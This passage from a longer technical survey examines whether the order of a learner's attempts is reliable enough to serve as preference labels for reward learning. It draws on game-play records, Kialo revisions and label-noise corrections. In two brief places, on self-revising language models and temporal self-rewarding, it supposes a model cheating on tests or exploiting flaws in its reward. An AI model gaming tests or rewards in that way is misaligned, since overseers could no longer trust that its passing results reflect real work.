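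Given these comparisons, most of the gain across such short rests is probably temporary, at least in this finger task. Bob can mostly ignore the dispute, because under both accounts the first sequence after a rest can be faster than the last one before it. Time order ranks such a pair correctly, but it misranks sequences within a bout when people slow down, as they did in both of Gupta and Rickard's 2026 experiments.

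### Signatures in time

If Bob knows the time of each attempt, not just the order, he can see when the learner rested and look for the patterns in the table.

| Departure from steady improvement | When it appears | What a rest does |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Builds up within a bout or session | Lifts it, partly within seconds |
| Warm-up loss | First few attempts after a break | Causes it |
| Exploratory attempts | Single attempts or short bursts, often early | No regular effect |
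| Motor noise | Every attempt, usually less with practice | No regular effect |
| Plateau | Many attempts at the same level | Sometimes a gain after a day or two |
| Change of method | A sudden drop, then a rise above the old level if it works | Probably little |

Warm-up loss is a short-lived drop in performance after a break. *The Influence of Movement Initiation Deficits on the Quantification of Retention* describes it as lasting only a few attempts in most tasks. Its cause is unknown, but one proposal is that people lose a kind of calibration. Warming up seems to work only with similar movements. The first attempt after a break should be better than the last one before it if fatigue dominates, and worse if warm-up loss does. A ten-second pause is probably too short for people to lose much calibration, but a night is long enough.

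Recovery from fatigue also takes different amounts of time. In *Recurrent boosting effects of short inactivity delays on performance*, people responded faster after 30 minutes of inactivity, but on the first day they soon lost this advantage when they resumed practice. *Practice Makes Imperfect* proposes a longer-lasting kind of fatigue that sleep removes, and finds overnight gains only in people whose performance had declined during training. A gain that fades within minutes of practice is therefore more likely to be recovery than learning, while an overnight gain could be either.

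Bob can cancel much of the effect of warm-up loss and fatigue by comparing attempts from the same position in different sessions. Suppose Alice plays five games each evening and improves by 1 point from one evening to the next. Warm-up loss lowers her quality by 2 points in the first game, and fatigue lowers it by 1 in the fourth and 2 in the fifth. The quality of her games is then −2, 0, 0, −1, −2 on one evening and −1, 1, 1, 0, −1 on the next. Ranking by time misorders four of the 25 pairs between the evenings, but it orders all five pairs from matching positions correctly. Within a single evening, it misorders five of the ten pairs, and two more are ties.

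Matching works only if the sessions are similar. If Alice plays late one evening after a day at work, she may already be tired in her first game. Matching also doesn't deal with exploratory attempts, since she can make them at any point in a session.

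## Large records of play and revision: how often the later attempt is better

People who play a game for fun decide for themselves how often to play, when to rest and when to give up. In the laboratory, the experimenter usually decides. Online games record this self-chosen practice for far more people than a laboratory could test. In the browser game Axon, for example, the player grows a nerve cell by clicking quickly on targets, and the score is the length of its branches. Stafford and Dewar (2013), in *Tracing the trajectory of skill learning with a very large sample*, analysed two months of play by 854,064 players. (Strictly speaking, they counted web browsers, so people who shared a computer appear as one player.)

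Most of these players made too few attempts to rank. They most commonly played only one game, and only about 5 per cent played more than nine. The average score rose with each game up to about the hundredth, after which too few players were left to show a clear pattern. Players who eventually reached the highest scores scored higher than others from their first game and improved faster.

Even so, the later of two games may often be the worse one. Stafford and Dewar estimate that players gained 3,000 points over about five games of practice, between the tenth and the fifteenth, or 600 points per game. Luck can change a score by much more than that. Agarwal, Burghardt and Lerman (2017), in *On Quitting*, a reanalysis of the same data, note that using several bonuses in a row can add more than 10,000 points. If a player's scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 10,000 points,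 the later game is worse 48 per cent of the time for neighbouring games and 42 per cent of the time for games five apart.

Players whose first five scores varied more had higher average scores in the next five games, with a correlation of 0.59. Stafford and Dewar link this to exploration. When they shuffled the scores among all players, the correlation disappeared, but shuffling also removes differences in skill. Better players may have more variable scores even without exploring more. If one player scores twice as much as another in every game, her average is twice as high and her variance four times as high. Stafford and Dewar say only an experiment that makes people explore could settle the question.

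### Stopping after a good game

Agarwal and colleagues divided each player's games into sessions, separated by breaks of at least two hours. They grouped players by skill, measured by their scores in their first three games, and found that scores rose within sessions in every group. Scores were unusually high in the last game of a session. Players were more likely to stop after beating their previous score by 10,000 to 15,000 points, so the high last score probably reflects when players chose to stop more than the effect of practice.

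A stopping rule can make the order of attempts look like a good or bad ranking of their quality even if the learner never improves. Suppose Alice has an even chance of winning each game. She ends one session at her first win and another at her first loss, and both last four games. The last game is then the only win in the first session and the only loss in the second.

| Alice stops after | Results (1 = win) | Pairs in the wrong order | First-step sum for winning |
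|---|---|---|---|
| Her first win | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0% | 3 |
| Her first loss | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 50% | −3 |

Bob correctly infers from the first session that Alice wants to win. She has learned nothing, but she stopped because she was satisfied, and time order gives the last game the most weight. He infers from the second session that she wants to lose.

Stafford and Dewar studied rest by comparing players who had spread their first ten games over more than a day with players who had not. Each player's best score in games 11 to 15 averaged 47,264 in the first group and 44,050 in the second, a difference of only 0.11 standard deviations. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that peaks at the end of sessions may have inflated the first group's scores. When they left out the last game before a break between sessions, they still found higher scores after the break, but they could not tell whether it had helped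 learning or relieved exhaustion.

### The people who remain

A curve of average score by game number compares different groups of people, because not everyone who plays a first game goes on to play a hundredth. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, describes how this can reverse a trend. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the person who asks a question can accept one answer as the best. Across all sessions, askers were more likely to accept answers written later in a session. But among sessions of equal length, they were less likely to accept each successive answer. People with longer sessions wrote better answers throughout, and only their sessions included late answers.

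The following invented acceptance rates have the same pattern.

| Answer in the session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with long sessions | 50% | 48% | 46% | 44% |
| Person with short sessions | 30% | 28% | – | – |
| Average | 40% | 38% | 46% | 44% |

Both people get steadily worse, but the average is higher at the end than at the beginning.

This would affect Bob if he pooled several learners and ranked their attempts by number, but not if he watched only Alice. Suppose the person with long sessions begins every answer with a greeting and the other never does. Pairing one person's answers with the other's gives six pairs with different positions, and the answer with the greeting comes later in five of them. Greetings therefore get a positive weight, although neither person changed how often they used them. Bob can avoid this by comparing attempts only with others by the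 same person.

Changes in who takes part can also hide improvement. Lerman cites a study of Reddit in which the average comment got shorter over the years, while comments by people who joined in the same year got longer.

Practice records from Lumosity, a website with short games for training mental skills, also include people who quit early. Among older users, those who quit early tended to score lower from the start and improve more slowly than those who continued. Averaging only the users who remain therefore makes practice look more effective than it is.

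The site's records are useful for studying breaks, which users take whenever they like. *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets* covers 39,157 people who played two of the games over five years. A model combining long-term skill with readiness for the particular task best described their learning. Fading readiness could be one explanation for the warm-up loss that laboratory studies find after breaks. In *Inferring latent learning factors in large-scale cognitive training data*, Steyvers and Schafer look for common patterns in the learning curves of 36,297 people across 51 Lumosity tasks.

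### Decline within a session

The clearest evidence of decline in team games comes from League of Legends, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Individual performance in team-based online games* (Sapienza, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 242,000 matches involving 16,665 active players, in a mode where players cannot choose their teammates. A session was a series of matches with breaks of no more than 15 minutes between them. In sessions of three or more matches, the win rate fell by more than 10 per cent from the first match to the last, and players' individual ratio of kills plus assists to deaths fell by more than 8 per cent. Both declines were smaller among very experienced players.

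Sapienza and colleagues suggest that mental fatigue, boredom or declining attention may cause the decline. When they shuffled the order of matches within sessions, the decline disappeared, so differences between players are unlikely to have caused it. A stopping rule still could have, because shuffling would also remove the trend from Alice's two sessions above.

The result of the latest match was among the best predictors of whether a player would stop. About 36 per cent of the matches in their prediction data were the last of a session. Suppose that players always have an even chance of winning, never tire, and stop after 38 per cent of their losses and 33 per cent of their wins. Their win rate would then be 52 per cent before the last match of a session and 46 per cent in it, a relative drop of about 10 per cent. A slightly greater tendency to stop after losing than after winning could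 therefore produce a decline of the reported size. Leaving out the last match of every session would help separate this effect from fatigue.

Whatever its cause, a decline of this size makes time order only slightly worse than guessing. If the win rate is 52 per cent in the first match and 46 per cent in the second, and the results are independent, the later result is worse in 28 per cent of pairs, better in 22 per cent and tied in the other half.

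Over players' whole histories, Sapienza and colleagues found almost no relation between experience and win rate. Players may still have learned. The game pairs them with opponents of similar skill, so someone who improves meets stronger opponents and still wins about half the time. Bob would have the same problem if Alice's grandfather had been holding back and tried harder as she got better, because her results would stay the same while her play improved.

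Other records of play and writing do not agree on what happens within a session.

| Record | Measure | Change during a session |
|---|---|---|
| Axon | Score | Rises, with a peak at the end |
| League of Legends, teammates assigned | Win rate | Falls by more than 10% |
| Dota 2, same type of character throughout | Number of actions | Rises by almost 10% |
| Dota 2, playing only with friends | Kills and assists relative to deaths | Falls |
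| Stack Exchange | Chance of acceptance | Falls |
| Reddit | Length, complexity and popularity of comments | Falls |

Sapienza, Peng and Ferrara (2018), in *Performance Dynamics and Success in Online Games*, started with 3.3 million matches of Dota 2, a team game much like League of Legends, and selected about 460,000 players who had played at least ten. Players' actions increased over successive matches, which they interpret as a warm-up effect. Most of the increase came in the last match, and they suggest that players stop once they are satisfied with their performance, as in Axon. However, the actions counted include a player's own deaths as well as kills and assists, and a longer match leaves more time for all of them. The increase is therefore weaker evidence of better play than a rise in the win rate would be.

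*The Influence of Social Ties on Performance in Team-based Online Games* (2018) reports that performance declined among Dota 2 players who played only with friends. Those who played only with strangers showed no trend as strong, although League of Legends players with assigned teammates got worse. Laboratory studies suggest that fatigue builds up within a session, but these records show no single pattern that an observer could correct for in every game.

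### Revisions of a written claim

A writer can compare a new version of a text with the old one and keep whichever is better, but Alice cannot replace a bad game with an earlier one. Later versions of a text should therefore be improvements more often than later games are.

In *Learning From Revisions*, Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021) used the order of revisions to train models that judge the quality of claims. Their data came from Kialo, a debating website where users suggest changes to each other's claims and moderators accept or reject them. One accepted change corrected "insure" to "ensure". They collected the histories of 124,312 claims and labelled the later version in each pair as the better one. Neighbouring versions gave 210,222 pairs. Adding pairs from further apart in the same history, and removing those in which the meaning had changed, brought the total to 377,659.

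To check the labels, two of the researchers judged a random sample of 315 revisions. They agreed that 292 (93 per cent) had improved the claim, eight had made no difference and six had made it worse, and they disagreed about the other nine. The judges had proposed the hypothesis themselves and apparently knew which version came later, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, time order is probably much more accurate here than for neighbouring games of Axon.

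The moderators may account for much of this accuracy. Suppose that 70 per cent of suggested changes are improvements, the rest make the claim worse, and moderators judge 85 per cent of each kind correctly. They then correctly accept 59.5 per cent of all suggestions and mistakenly accept 4.5 per cent, so 93 per cent of accepted changes are improvements, a higher rate than either the suggestions or the moderators reach alone.

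Selection by moderators also keeps many of the usual exceptions to steady improvement out of the history. When a tired user suggests a bad change, it usually doesn't appear there. A plateau adds few ties because nobody records a new version when the text stays the same. Removing pairs whose meaning changed probably also removed some experiments.

The best model's ranking matched the date order for 77.7 per cent of unseen pairs. The test labels also came from the dates, so this figure does not measure how well the model judges quality. The match rate was 76.2 per cent for neighbouring versions and 81.0 per cent for versions four revisions apart, as one would expect if improvements accumulate. It dropped to 74.9 per cent for versions six or more revisions apart, perhaps because there were few such pairs.

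Some features of later versions are easier to learn than others. The model agreed with the date order in 89 per cent of pairs where the revision had added or corrected a link, 84 per cent where it had corrected spelling or grammar, and 70 per cent where it had clarified the claim. Choosing the longer version matched the date order in about 61 per cent of cases. An observer could therefore infer that people revise claims to make them longer, just as Bob inferred that Alice wanted to tap the table.

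The goal inferred from the order of revisions also depends on which faults people fix. In a study of Kialo by Skitalinskaya and colleagues, one researcher rated which of 15 aspects of quality each sampled revision had improved. From how these ratings related to the types of revision, the researchers conclude that revisions on Kialo mainly improve the general form of a claim. A model trained to rank later versions higher may therefore learn to recognize a tidy claim without learning what makes a claim convincing.

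In *To Revise or Not to Revise*, Skitalinskaya and Wachsmuth (2023) ask whether a claim needs revising at all. They treat the last version in each revision history as good enough, along with 86,482 claims that nobody had revised. They acknowledge that a claim may remain unchanged because it is good or because nobody noticed its faults. Their best model was right 67.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but the labels used to judge it again come from the revision history.

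The researchers removed every history in which someone had restored an earlier version, because the users might have been fighting over the text. Suppose a claim goes from version A to version B and back to A. Time order ranks B above A and then A above B, so the two comparisons cancel at the first step of fitting. If a moderator restored A because it was better, the last change was the informative one, and it would make more sense to keep only the comparison that ranks A above B.

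Skitalinskaya and Wachsmuth also caution that people who revise their own writing may lack the skill to improve it. A writer who cannot see what is wrong with the old version may also miss that the new one is worse. On Kialo, other people suggest and approve the changes, so its 93 per cent figure does not measure how reliable self-revision is.

### Language models that revise their answers

A language model that revises its own answer has the old version in front of it, but there may be no moderator to reject a bad change. Let $a$ be the share of its first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Its accuracy after revision is

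$$a'=a+(1-a)f-as$$

so revision helps only if $(1-a)f>as$. A model that starts with 80 per cent of its answers right must fix wrong answers more than four times as often as it spoils right ones. If it fixes 20 per cent of the wrong ones and spoils 10 per cent of the right ones, its accuracy falls to 76 per cent. In this case, the second answer is better for 4 per cent of questions and worse for 8 per cent, so time order is wrong in two thirds of the pairs that differ in quality.

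In experiments around 2023, language models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback often became less accurate. This finding does not directly apply to the systems of 2025 and 2026, because developers now train reasoning models to check their work before they answer, and models that write code can often run tests on it. Tests can serve the same purpose as Kialo's moderators, as long as the model cannot pass them by cheating.

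One can also rank answers from two versions of a model. The method in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* prefers a later version's answers to an earlier one's. For every model tested, this worked better than both the ordinary self-rewarding procedure and the initial fine-tuning alone.

Old and new answers contrast clearly, but the two versions of the learner that wrote them probably differ in more than quality. If the later version also writes longer answers, for instance, training on such pairs can reward length.

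The results compare the trained models, for example by how often a judge prefers their answers on a standard set of questions. They are evidence that the method improves a model, but they do not show how often the later version's answer to a given question is better. To measure that, judges would have to compare pairs of answers without knowing which version wrote each one. If a model had started to exploit flaws in its reward, the same method would train it on pairs ranked in the wrong order.

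### What experiments can add

Stafford and Dewar still regard controlled experiments as the best way to find causes. They had enough players to compare people with similar first scores, some of whom later took a long break and some of whom did not. But the players chose their own breaks, and a player who returned the next day may have been more interested in the game than one who didn't. An experimenter can assign breaks at random. Das and colleagues did much the same on a smaller scale when they compared typing practice with and without short rests.

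Random assignment would also help to separate fatigue from players' decisions about when to stop. If the game ended some sessions after a randomly chosen number of matches, players would not have chosen which match was last in those sessions, and any remaining decline would be due to the matches already played. However, Stafford and Vaci, who review research on skill in digital games, note obstacles to such experiments. Stopping people in the middle of an enjoyable session would also interfere with the voluntary practice that makes these records valuable.

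An experiment that fixes the number of attempts avoids the selection caused by people leaving, but it loses the information that their decision to leave provides. If Alice stops as soon as she wins, Bob learns something about her goal that he would not learn if she had to play exactly ten games.

None of these studies of play reports how often a later attempt by the same person was worse. For Axon, at least, this would be easy to check, because Stafford and Dewar published their data. For each player, one could count the pairs of games in which the later score was lower, grouped by the number of games between them, with and without the last game of each session. The recorded times are accurate only to the hour, but the order of the games is enough for this count.

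## Noise models and what each can absorb

The Bradley-Terry model hardly allows for the careless mistakes people sometimes make even when one attempt is clearly better. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so this is equivalent to reversing 5 per cent of the labels. Bob could make a similar allowance when he ranks Alice's games by date, but whether it helps depends on which pairs of games are ranked wrongly. The numbers in the examples about Alice are again invented.

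### A constant share of wrong labels

Let $e$ be the probability that a label is reversed, $d$ the estimated return of the higher-ranked attempt minus that of the lower-ranked one, and $\sigma(d)=1/(1+\exp(-d))$ the Bradley-Terry probability. The probability of the recorded order is then a mixture:

$$P_e(d)=(1-e)\,\sigma(d)+e\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

This never falls below $e$, so no pair can add more than $-\log e$ to the loss, or 2.3 for $e=0.1$. The slope of the loss shows how hard a pair pulls the estimated returns towards the recorded order. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model the pull is $1-\sigma(d)$, and under the mixture it is

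$$f(d)=\frac{(1-2e)\,\sigma(d)\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)}{e+(1-2e)\,\sigma(d)}$$

| Gap $d$ | −4 | −1.1 | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull without correction | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Pull with $e=0.1$ | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

When the current reward function strongly contradicts a pair's order, the pair contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.12 instead of 0.98. The gradient is largest at a reward gap of about −1.1, so mild contradictions count more than strong ones. LOGEL's lower bound on step sizes limits the effect of setbacks in a similar way.

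This protection works only if the reward function is already roughly right. The mixture loss flattens out when a label strongly contradicts the reward function, so the loss can have several minima. A fit that starts in the wrong place will discount correct labels as errors.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes another correction for a known flip rate, which subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels:

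$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-e)\,L(d)-e\,L(-d)}{1-2e}$$

Here $L(d)=-\log\sigma(d)$ is the ordinary loss. The corrected loss is right on average if the flips are random, but it does not give suspicious pairs less weight. With $e=0.1$, the pair at −4 has a gradient of magnitude 1.11, which is larger than without the correction. At $e=0.5$ the labels contain no information, and the denominator is zero.

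### A separate weight for each pair

A constant rate applies equally to all pairs, although some labels are much more doubtful than others. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every pair its own reliability weight $w$, which replaces $1-e$ in the mixture. A weight of 1 keeps the label, one half removes its influence, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps each weight at exactly 1 unless the label clearly conflicts with the fitted model.

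It is hard to tell from a single label whether it was flipped. If half the labels were flipped, even someone who knew the true reward function would misjudge at least $1/(1+\exp|d|)$ of the labels at a reward gap of $d$, which is 27 per cent at a gap of 1 and 5 per cent at a gap of 3. Finding every flip among $n$ pairs requires gaps of about $\log n$, or 6.9 for a thousand pairs.

Luo and colleagues tested several corrections in simulations where 10 to 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. The errors were random in one design, and in the other they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, so they also biased the direction of the inferred weights. The second design is the closest of these tests to a habit that grows with practice. The table gives the average relative error, which measures the distance between the inferred and true weights, including their overall size, and the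 average angle error, which measures direction alone.

| Method | Random: relative | Random: angle | Feature-dependent: relative | Feature-dependent: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| No correction | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Subtracting expected flips | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Constant-rate likelihood | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.530 | 0.571 |
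| Weight per pair | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 |

The corrections greatly reduce the relative error but hardly change the angle, so most of the gain is in the overall size of the weights, which does not affect what counts as improvement. When the errors depend on the features, the best method removes only about 6 per cent of the extra angle error that the wrong labels cause. Luo and colleagues' theoretical guarantee holds only if the first fit already points in nearly the right direction, and they note that a minority of feature-dependent flips can prevent this. They also tuned every method on correctly labelled pairs, which Bob does not have.

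The method is much better at finding obvious mistakes. When flips occurred only in clear-cut pairs, and in at most 10 per cent of the data, it flagged 95 per cent of the flipped labels and less than 1 per cent of the correct ones.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the model itself instead of first learning a reward function. They flipped 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels at random and compared the resulting models with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. As the share of flipped labels rose, the win rate fell from 45.9 to 34.5 per cent with ordinary DPO, but stayed between 53.4 and 55.1 per cent when each pair had its own weight.

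This gain may not have come from finding the flipped labels. The weighted method also won 52.8 per cent of comparisons when no labels had been flipped. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did equally well even though it applied its corrections to right and wrong labels at the same rate.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also separates random errors from systematic ones. It tests reward models trained on graded judgements, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Performance stayed stable under a systematic shift in the grades. With random labels, the average score on one benchmark fell from 0.80 when they made up 25 per cent of the data to 0.76 at 50 per cent, 0.72 at 75 per cent and 0.53, close to chance, at 100 per cent. A shift in how strongly judges express a preference is mild compared with the errors that come from ranking attempts by time, which can reverse the preference itself.

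*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability depend on the content of the pair. This could in principle describe a judge misled by a particular feature, but Luo and colleagues point out that the method finds the right answer only if its model of the flips is correct. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) instead uses reward-learning losses that resist random label errors, but not errors that consistently favour one feature.

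### Errors that depend on the gap

Errors in time order are more common between attempts of similar quality. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several error patterns of this kind to random errors. They trained simulated robots with RIME, a method that filters out or reverses labels that are implausible under its reward model. They ran each setting five times.

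At an error rate of 30 per cent, the average return on HalfCheetah was 473 with random errors, 381 with errors on attempts that looked similar, and 182 with errors on attempts with similar predicted returns. On a walking robot, the average return was lowest with random errors, at 363, compared with 517 for errors on similar-looking attempts and 498 for errors on attempts with similar predicted returns. The spreads were often above 100, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Methods without a filter often did as well as RIME or better. On HalfCheetah, RIME failed to come first in 94 per cent of cases.

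For errors on similar returns, Li and colleagues reversed every pair whose predicted gap was below a threshold, so the labels for close pairs were always wrong. This is harsher than the noise from time order, which gets close pairs wrong about half the time.

Another of their experiments suggests that errors on close pairs can be fairly harmless. They used a small vision-language model as the judge in CartPole, where the learner must balance a pole on a cart. The model mislabelled 46 per cent of pairs, mostly ones with similar images, yet the learner reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. But in a harder football task, the learner did not succeed with either kind of label.

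Bob does not know how similar two games are in quality, but he knows how far apart they were. Suppose Alice's average quality rises by 0.2 standard deviations per game, and her games vary independently around this trend. By the earlier formula for fluctuations around a trend, the later of two games $k$ apart is better with probability

$$P_k=\Phi\left(\frac{0.2\,k}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

This gives 0.56 for neighbouring games, 0.76 for games five apart and 0.92 for games ten apart. Bob could therefore follow a minimum-gap rule, ignoring all pairs closer than some distance. The table shows the effect for a record of 20 games.

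| Smallest distance used | Pairs kept | Expected share in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 21% |
| 5 | 120 | 11% |
| 10 | 55 | 4% |

A minimum distance of five brings the error rate below the roughly 15 per cent that T-REX tolerated with swapped neighbours. But the rule discards most comparisons between games in the middle of the record. With a minimum distance of ten, the tenth game appears in only one pair, while the first and last games each appear in ten.

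The gain is also smaller than it appears in the table. With all pairs, the first-step coefficients of the 20 games run from −19 to 19 in steps of 2. With a minimum distance of ten, they run from −10 to −1 for the first ten games and from 1 to 10 for the rest. The two sets are nearly proportional, so the first step has nearly the same direction in both cases. The minimum distance matters more later in the fitting, when contradicted pairs would otherwise have the most influence.

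Bob could instead keep close pairs and set $e=1-P_k$ in the mixture. At the first step, a pair of neighbours would then count for 0.11 and a pair ten apart for 0.84. He would need to know how fast Alice improves relative to her ordinary variation, which he cannot measure without scores, but he could use an estimate from similar learners whose scores are known.

Neither version works when average quality plateaus. The later game is then better half the time at every distance, while any habit that is still growing differs more between distant games. In the earlier example, where Alice stops improving after four games but keeps tapping the table more, a minimum distance of four leaves ten pairs, only one of them tied in quality. The first-step sums are 20 for quality and 30 for tapping, so the error is still 56 degrees, as it was with all 28 pairs. After a complete fit, it is still 45 degrees.

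### Giving the learner a curve

Bob could model how Alice's skill changes over the whole record instead of correcting one pair at a time. TrueSkill Through Time, a rating method for competitive games, assumes that each player has a hidden skill that drifts from one date to the next. Performance in a game is skill plus random variation, and the player with the better performance wins. The method estimates skill at each date from both earlier and later results, so a single surprising game has limited influence.

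A version for Bob would use estimated returns in place of wins and losses. Suppose skill rises by $b$ per game on average, with a random drift of standard deviation $\gamma$ per game, and performance varies around skill with standard deviation $s$. The later of two games $k$ apart is then better with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{k\,b}{\sqrt{2s^2+k\gamma^2}}\right)$$

With $b=0.2s$ and $\gamma=0.5s$, the probability that the later game is better is 0.55 for adjacent games, 0.71 for games five apart and 0.83 for games ten apart. Drift makes distant comparisons less reliable than in the minimum-gap calculation, but the model now allows plateaus and temporary setbacks.

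The usual rating model has no upward trend, because players can get worse as well as better. If Bob reversed the sign of his reward function, every rise in estimated skill would become a fall, and a model without a trend would assign the reversed record the same probability. All his information about which direction is good therefore comes from the assumed average gain $b$.

Monotone curve fitting assumes only that the underlying quality never falls. It fits a non-decreasing curve to the estimated returns with the smallest squared error, by averaging neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. For example, the returns 2, 5, 4, 7, 3, 8 become 2, 4.5, 4.5, 5, 5, 8. Bob would look for a reward function whose estimated returns, on a fixed scale, stay close to such a curve.

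This handles plateaus better than the ranking loss does, because it doesn't penalise flat stretches. In the tapping example, quality fits the curve perfectly, so the ties no longer favour tapping. But tapping never falls either, so it fits just as well. Once the quality of Alice's games varies at random, tapping fits better because it rises without any noise.

This method also gives the wrong answer if a learner's decline lasts. For a learner whose quality goes 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, the squared error is 5 under the true reward function and 4.67 under its opposite, which gives 0, −3, −2, −1, 0. So Bob would conclude that she was trying to play badly, as he did with time order.

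### Separating fatigue from skill

Sports scientists have a model in which practice both helps and harms. The fitness-fatigue model, which dates from the 1970s, describes performance on day $t$ as

$$p(t)=p_0+k_1\sum_{r<t}u(r)\,e^{-(t-r)/T_1}-k_2\sum_{r<t}u(r)\,e^{-(t-r)/T_2}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms, $p_0$ the starting level and $u(r)$ the amount of training on day $r$. The first sum is fitness, which fades slowly, and the second is fatigue, which fades quickly. With the common textbook values $T_1=42$ days, $T_2=7$ days and $k_2=2k_1$, a single session lowers performance for almost six days. It then raises performance, with the greatest benefit after about three weeks.

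The model has well-known weaknesses. Its parameters can compensate for one another, so very different values often fit the same athlete's record almost equally well, and a good fit to past results does not guarantee good predictions. It also reduces training to a single number and assumes that twice as much training has twice the effect, with no ceiling. Bob has the further problem that $p(t)$ is the quality he is trying to learn to measure, and the time constants for physical training would not suit an evening of board games.

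In this model, rest breaks help separate skill from fatigue. Suppose Alice's performance at the end of a session is 4, and that this is her skill minus her fatigue. Her skill could be 4 with no fatigue, or 10 with a fatigue of 6. If she then rests long enough to halve her fatigue without losing any skill, and her performance rises to 6, her fatigue must have been 4 and her skill 8. In uninterrupted practice, skill and fatigue both grow with the number of games, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

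Bob can use the same idea without scores by checking each feature before and after a rest. If Alice slows down at the end of every evening and is quick again the next day, her slowness is probably a sign of fatigue, and Bob can remove slowness from the reward function. The test fails for habits that persist overnight. If Alice taps as much at the start of one evening as she did at the end of the evening before, Bob can't use the test to tell tapping from a lasting skill.

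### Manufacturing an order with noise

Another way to avoid the errors in time order is to generate new attempts whose order is more reliable. D-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in their work on automatically ranked demonstrations, first trains a policy to copy the recorded behaviour. It then replaces a growing share of the copy's actions with random ones and ranks the resulting attempts from least to most noisy, with the least noisy as the best. T-REX learns a reward function from this ranking. The method assumes that the copy is better than random play and that more noise makes it worse.

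Brown and colleagues checked the second assumption on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. They used five attempts at each of 20 noise levels for the robots, and 20 attempts at each of five levels for the games. Average performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased.

New agents trained on the resulting reward functions beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The return was 973 on HalfCheetah, compared with 188 for the demonstration, and 2,072 on Hopper, compared with 1,168. These figures come from the best of three training runs, and the Hopper result varied widely between trials. In Pong the agent scored −9.5, while the demonstrations averaged 3.7.

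D-REX does not use the dates of the attempts. If Bob copied Alice's play, it would not matter whether she had stopped improving or had got worse, as long as her play was still clearly better than random. He knows the order of the noise levels because he set them himself.

But noise destroys habits as well as skill. Suppose Alice's games have a quality of 4 and contain three taps, while random play has neither. Replacing a share $\eta$ of her actions with random ones reduces both by about that share. The inferred weights on quality and tapping are then in the ratio 4 to 3, an error of 37 degrees. Time order would give no weight to tapping if she had always tapped equally often. D-REX therefore wrongly gives weight to constant habits, and it does not solve the problem of growing ones, because the copied games contain those too.

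Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) object in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and not the distances between them. They prove that, for three attempts, minimising the ranking loss puts the middle return halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0, 1 and 100 per cent therefore lead to the same result as levels of 0, 50 and 100 per cent. The same objection applies to dates, since games on days 1, 2 and 100 produce the same labels as games on days 1, 50 and 100.

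Their method, SSRR, fits a curve that relates performance to the noise level $\eta$:

$$q(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0$$

The four numbers $c$, $k$, $x_0$ and $y_0$ set the curve's height, steepness and position. In tests with known scores, such curves explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in average performance, compared with 81.2 per cent under D-REX's assumption. When the scores are unknown, SSRR first learns a rough reward function and a policy by imitation. It adds noise to the policy, fits the curve to the rough rewards of the noisy attempts, and trains a new reward function to match the curve.

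In three simulated robot tasks, the final reward functions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true reward. The original D-REX reached 0.85 on HalfCheetah, 0.62 on Ant and practically zero on Hopper. The curve explains only part of this gap, since D-REX's correlation on Hopper rose to 0.88 when it received the same noisy attempts as SSRR. On Ant, however, D-REX reached only 0.20 with those attempts, while SSRR reached 0.97.

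Agents trained on SSRR's rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the average return of the demonstrations, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For both methods, the experimenters chose the best of five reward functions by comparing them with the true reward. In a test with a real robot, the robot's table tennis strokes were about 32 per cent faster than the human examples, but the comparison included only its successful strokes.

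Bob could try to fit a curve to dates in the same way, replacing $q$ with a power or exponential law of practice. This would be much harder to justify, because the passing of time does not cause performance to rise in the way that adding noise causes it to fall. He would also need a rough reward function to find the shape of the curve, and any bias in that function would carry over into the final one.

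### Order within one attempt

Ranking the moments within a single attempt by their order raises similar problems, and researchers have developed models for attempts that include searching. *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (Burke, Lu and colleagues, 2020) is about getting a robot to find a tumour-like lump in a container of gel. A person demonstrating this has to search first, so most of the recorded images may show nothing useful. Methods that reward whatever appears often in demonstrations then assign high rewards to the useless images.

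Probabilistic temporal ranking assumes instead that later images tend to be better. It draws pairs of images from the same scan and applies the Bradley-Terry formula, with the later image as the winner. It also assumes that similar-looking images have similar rewards.

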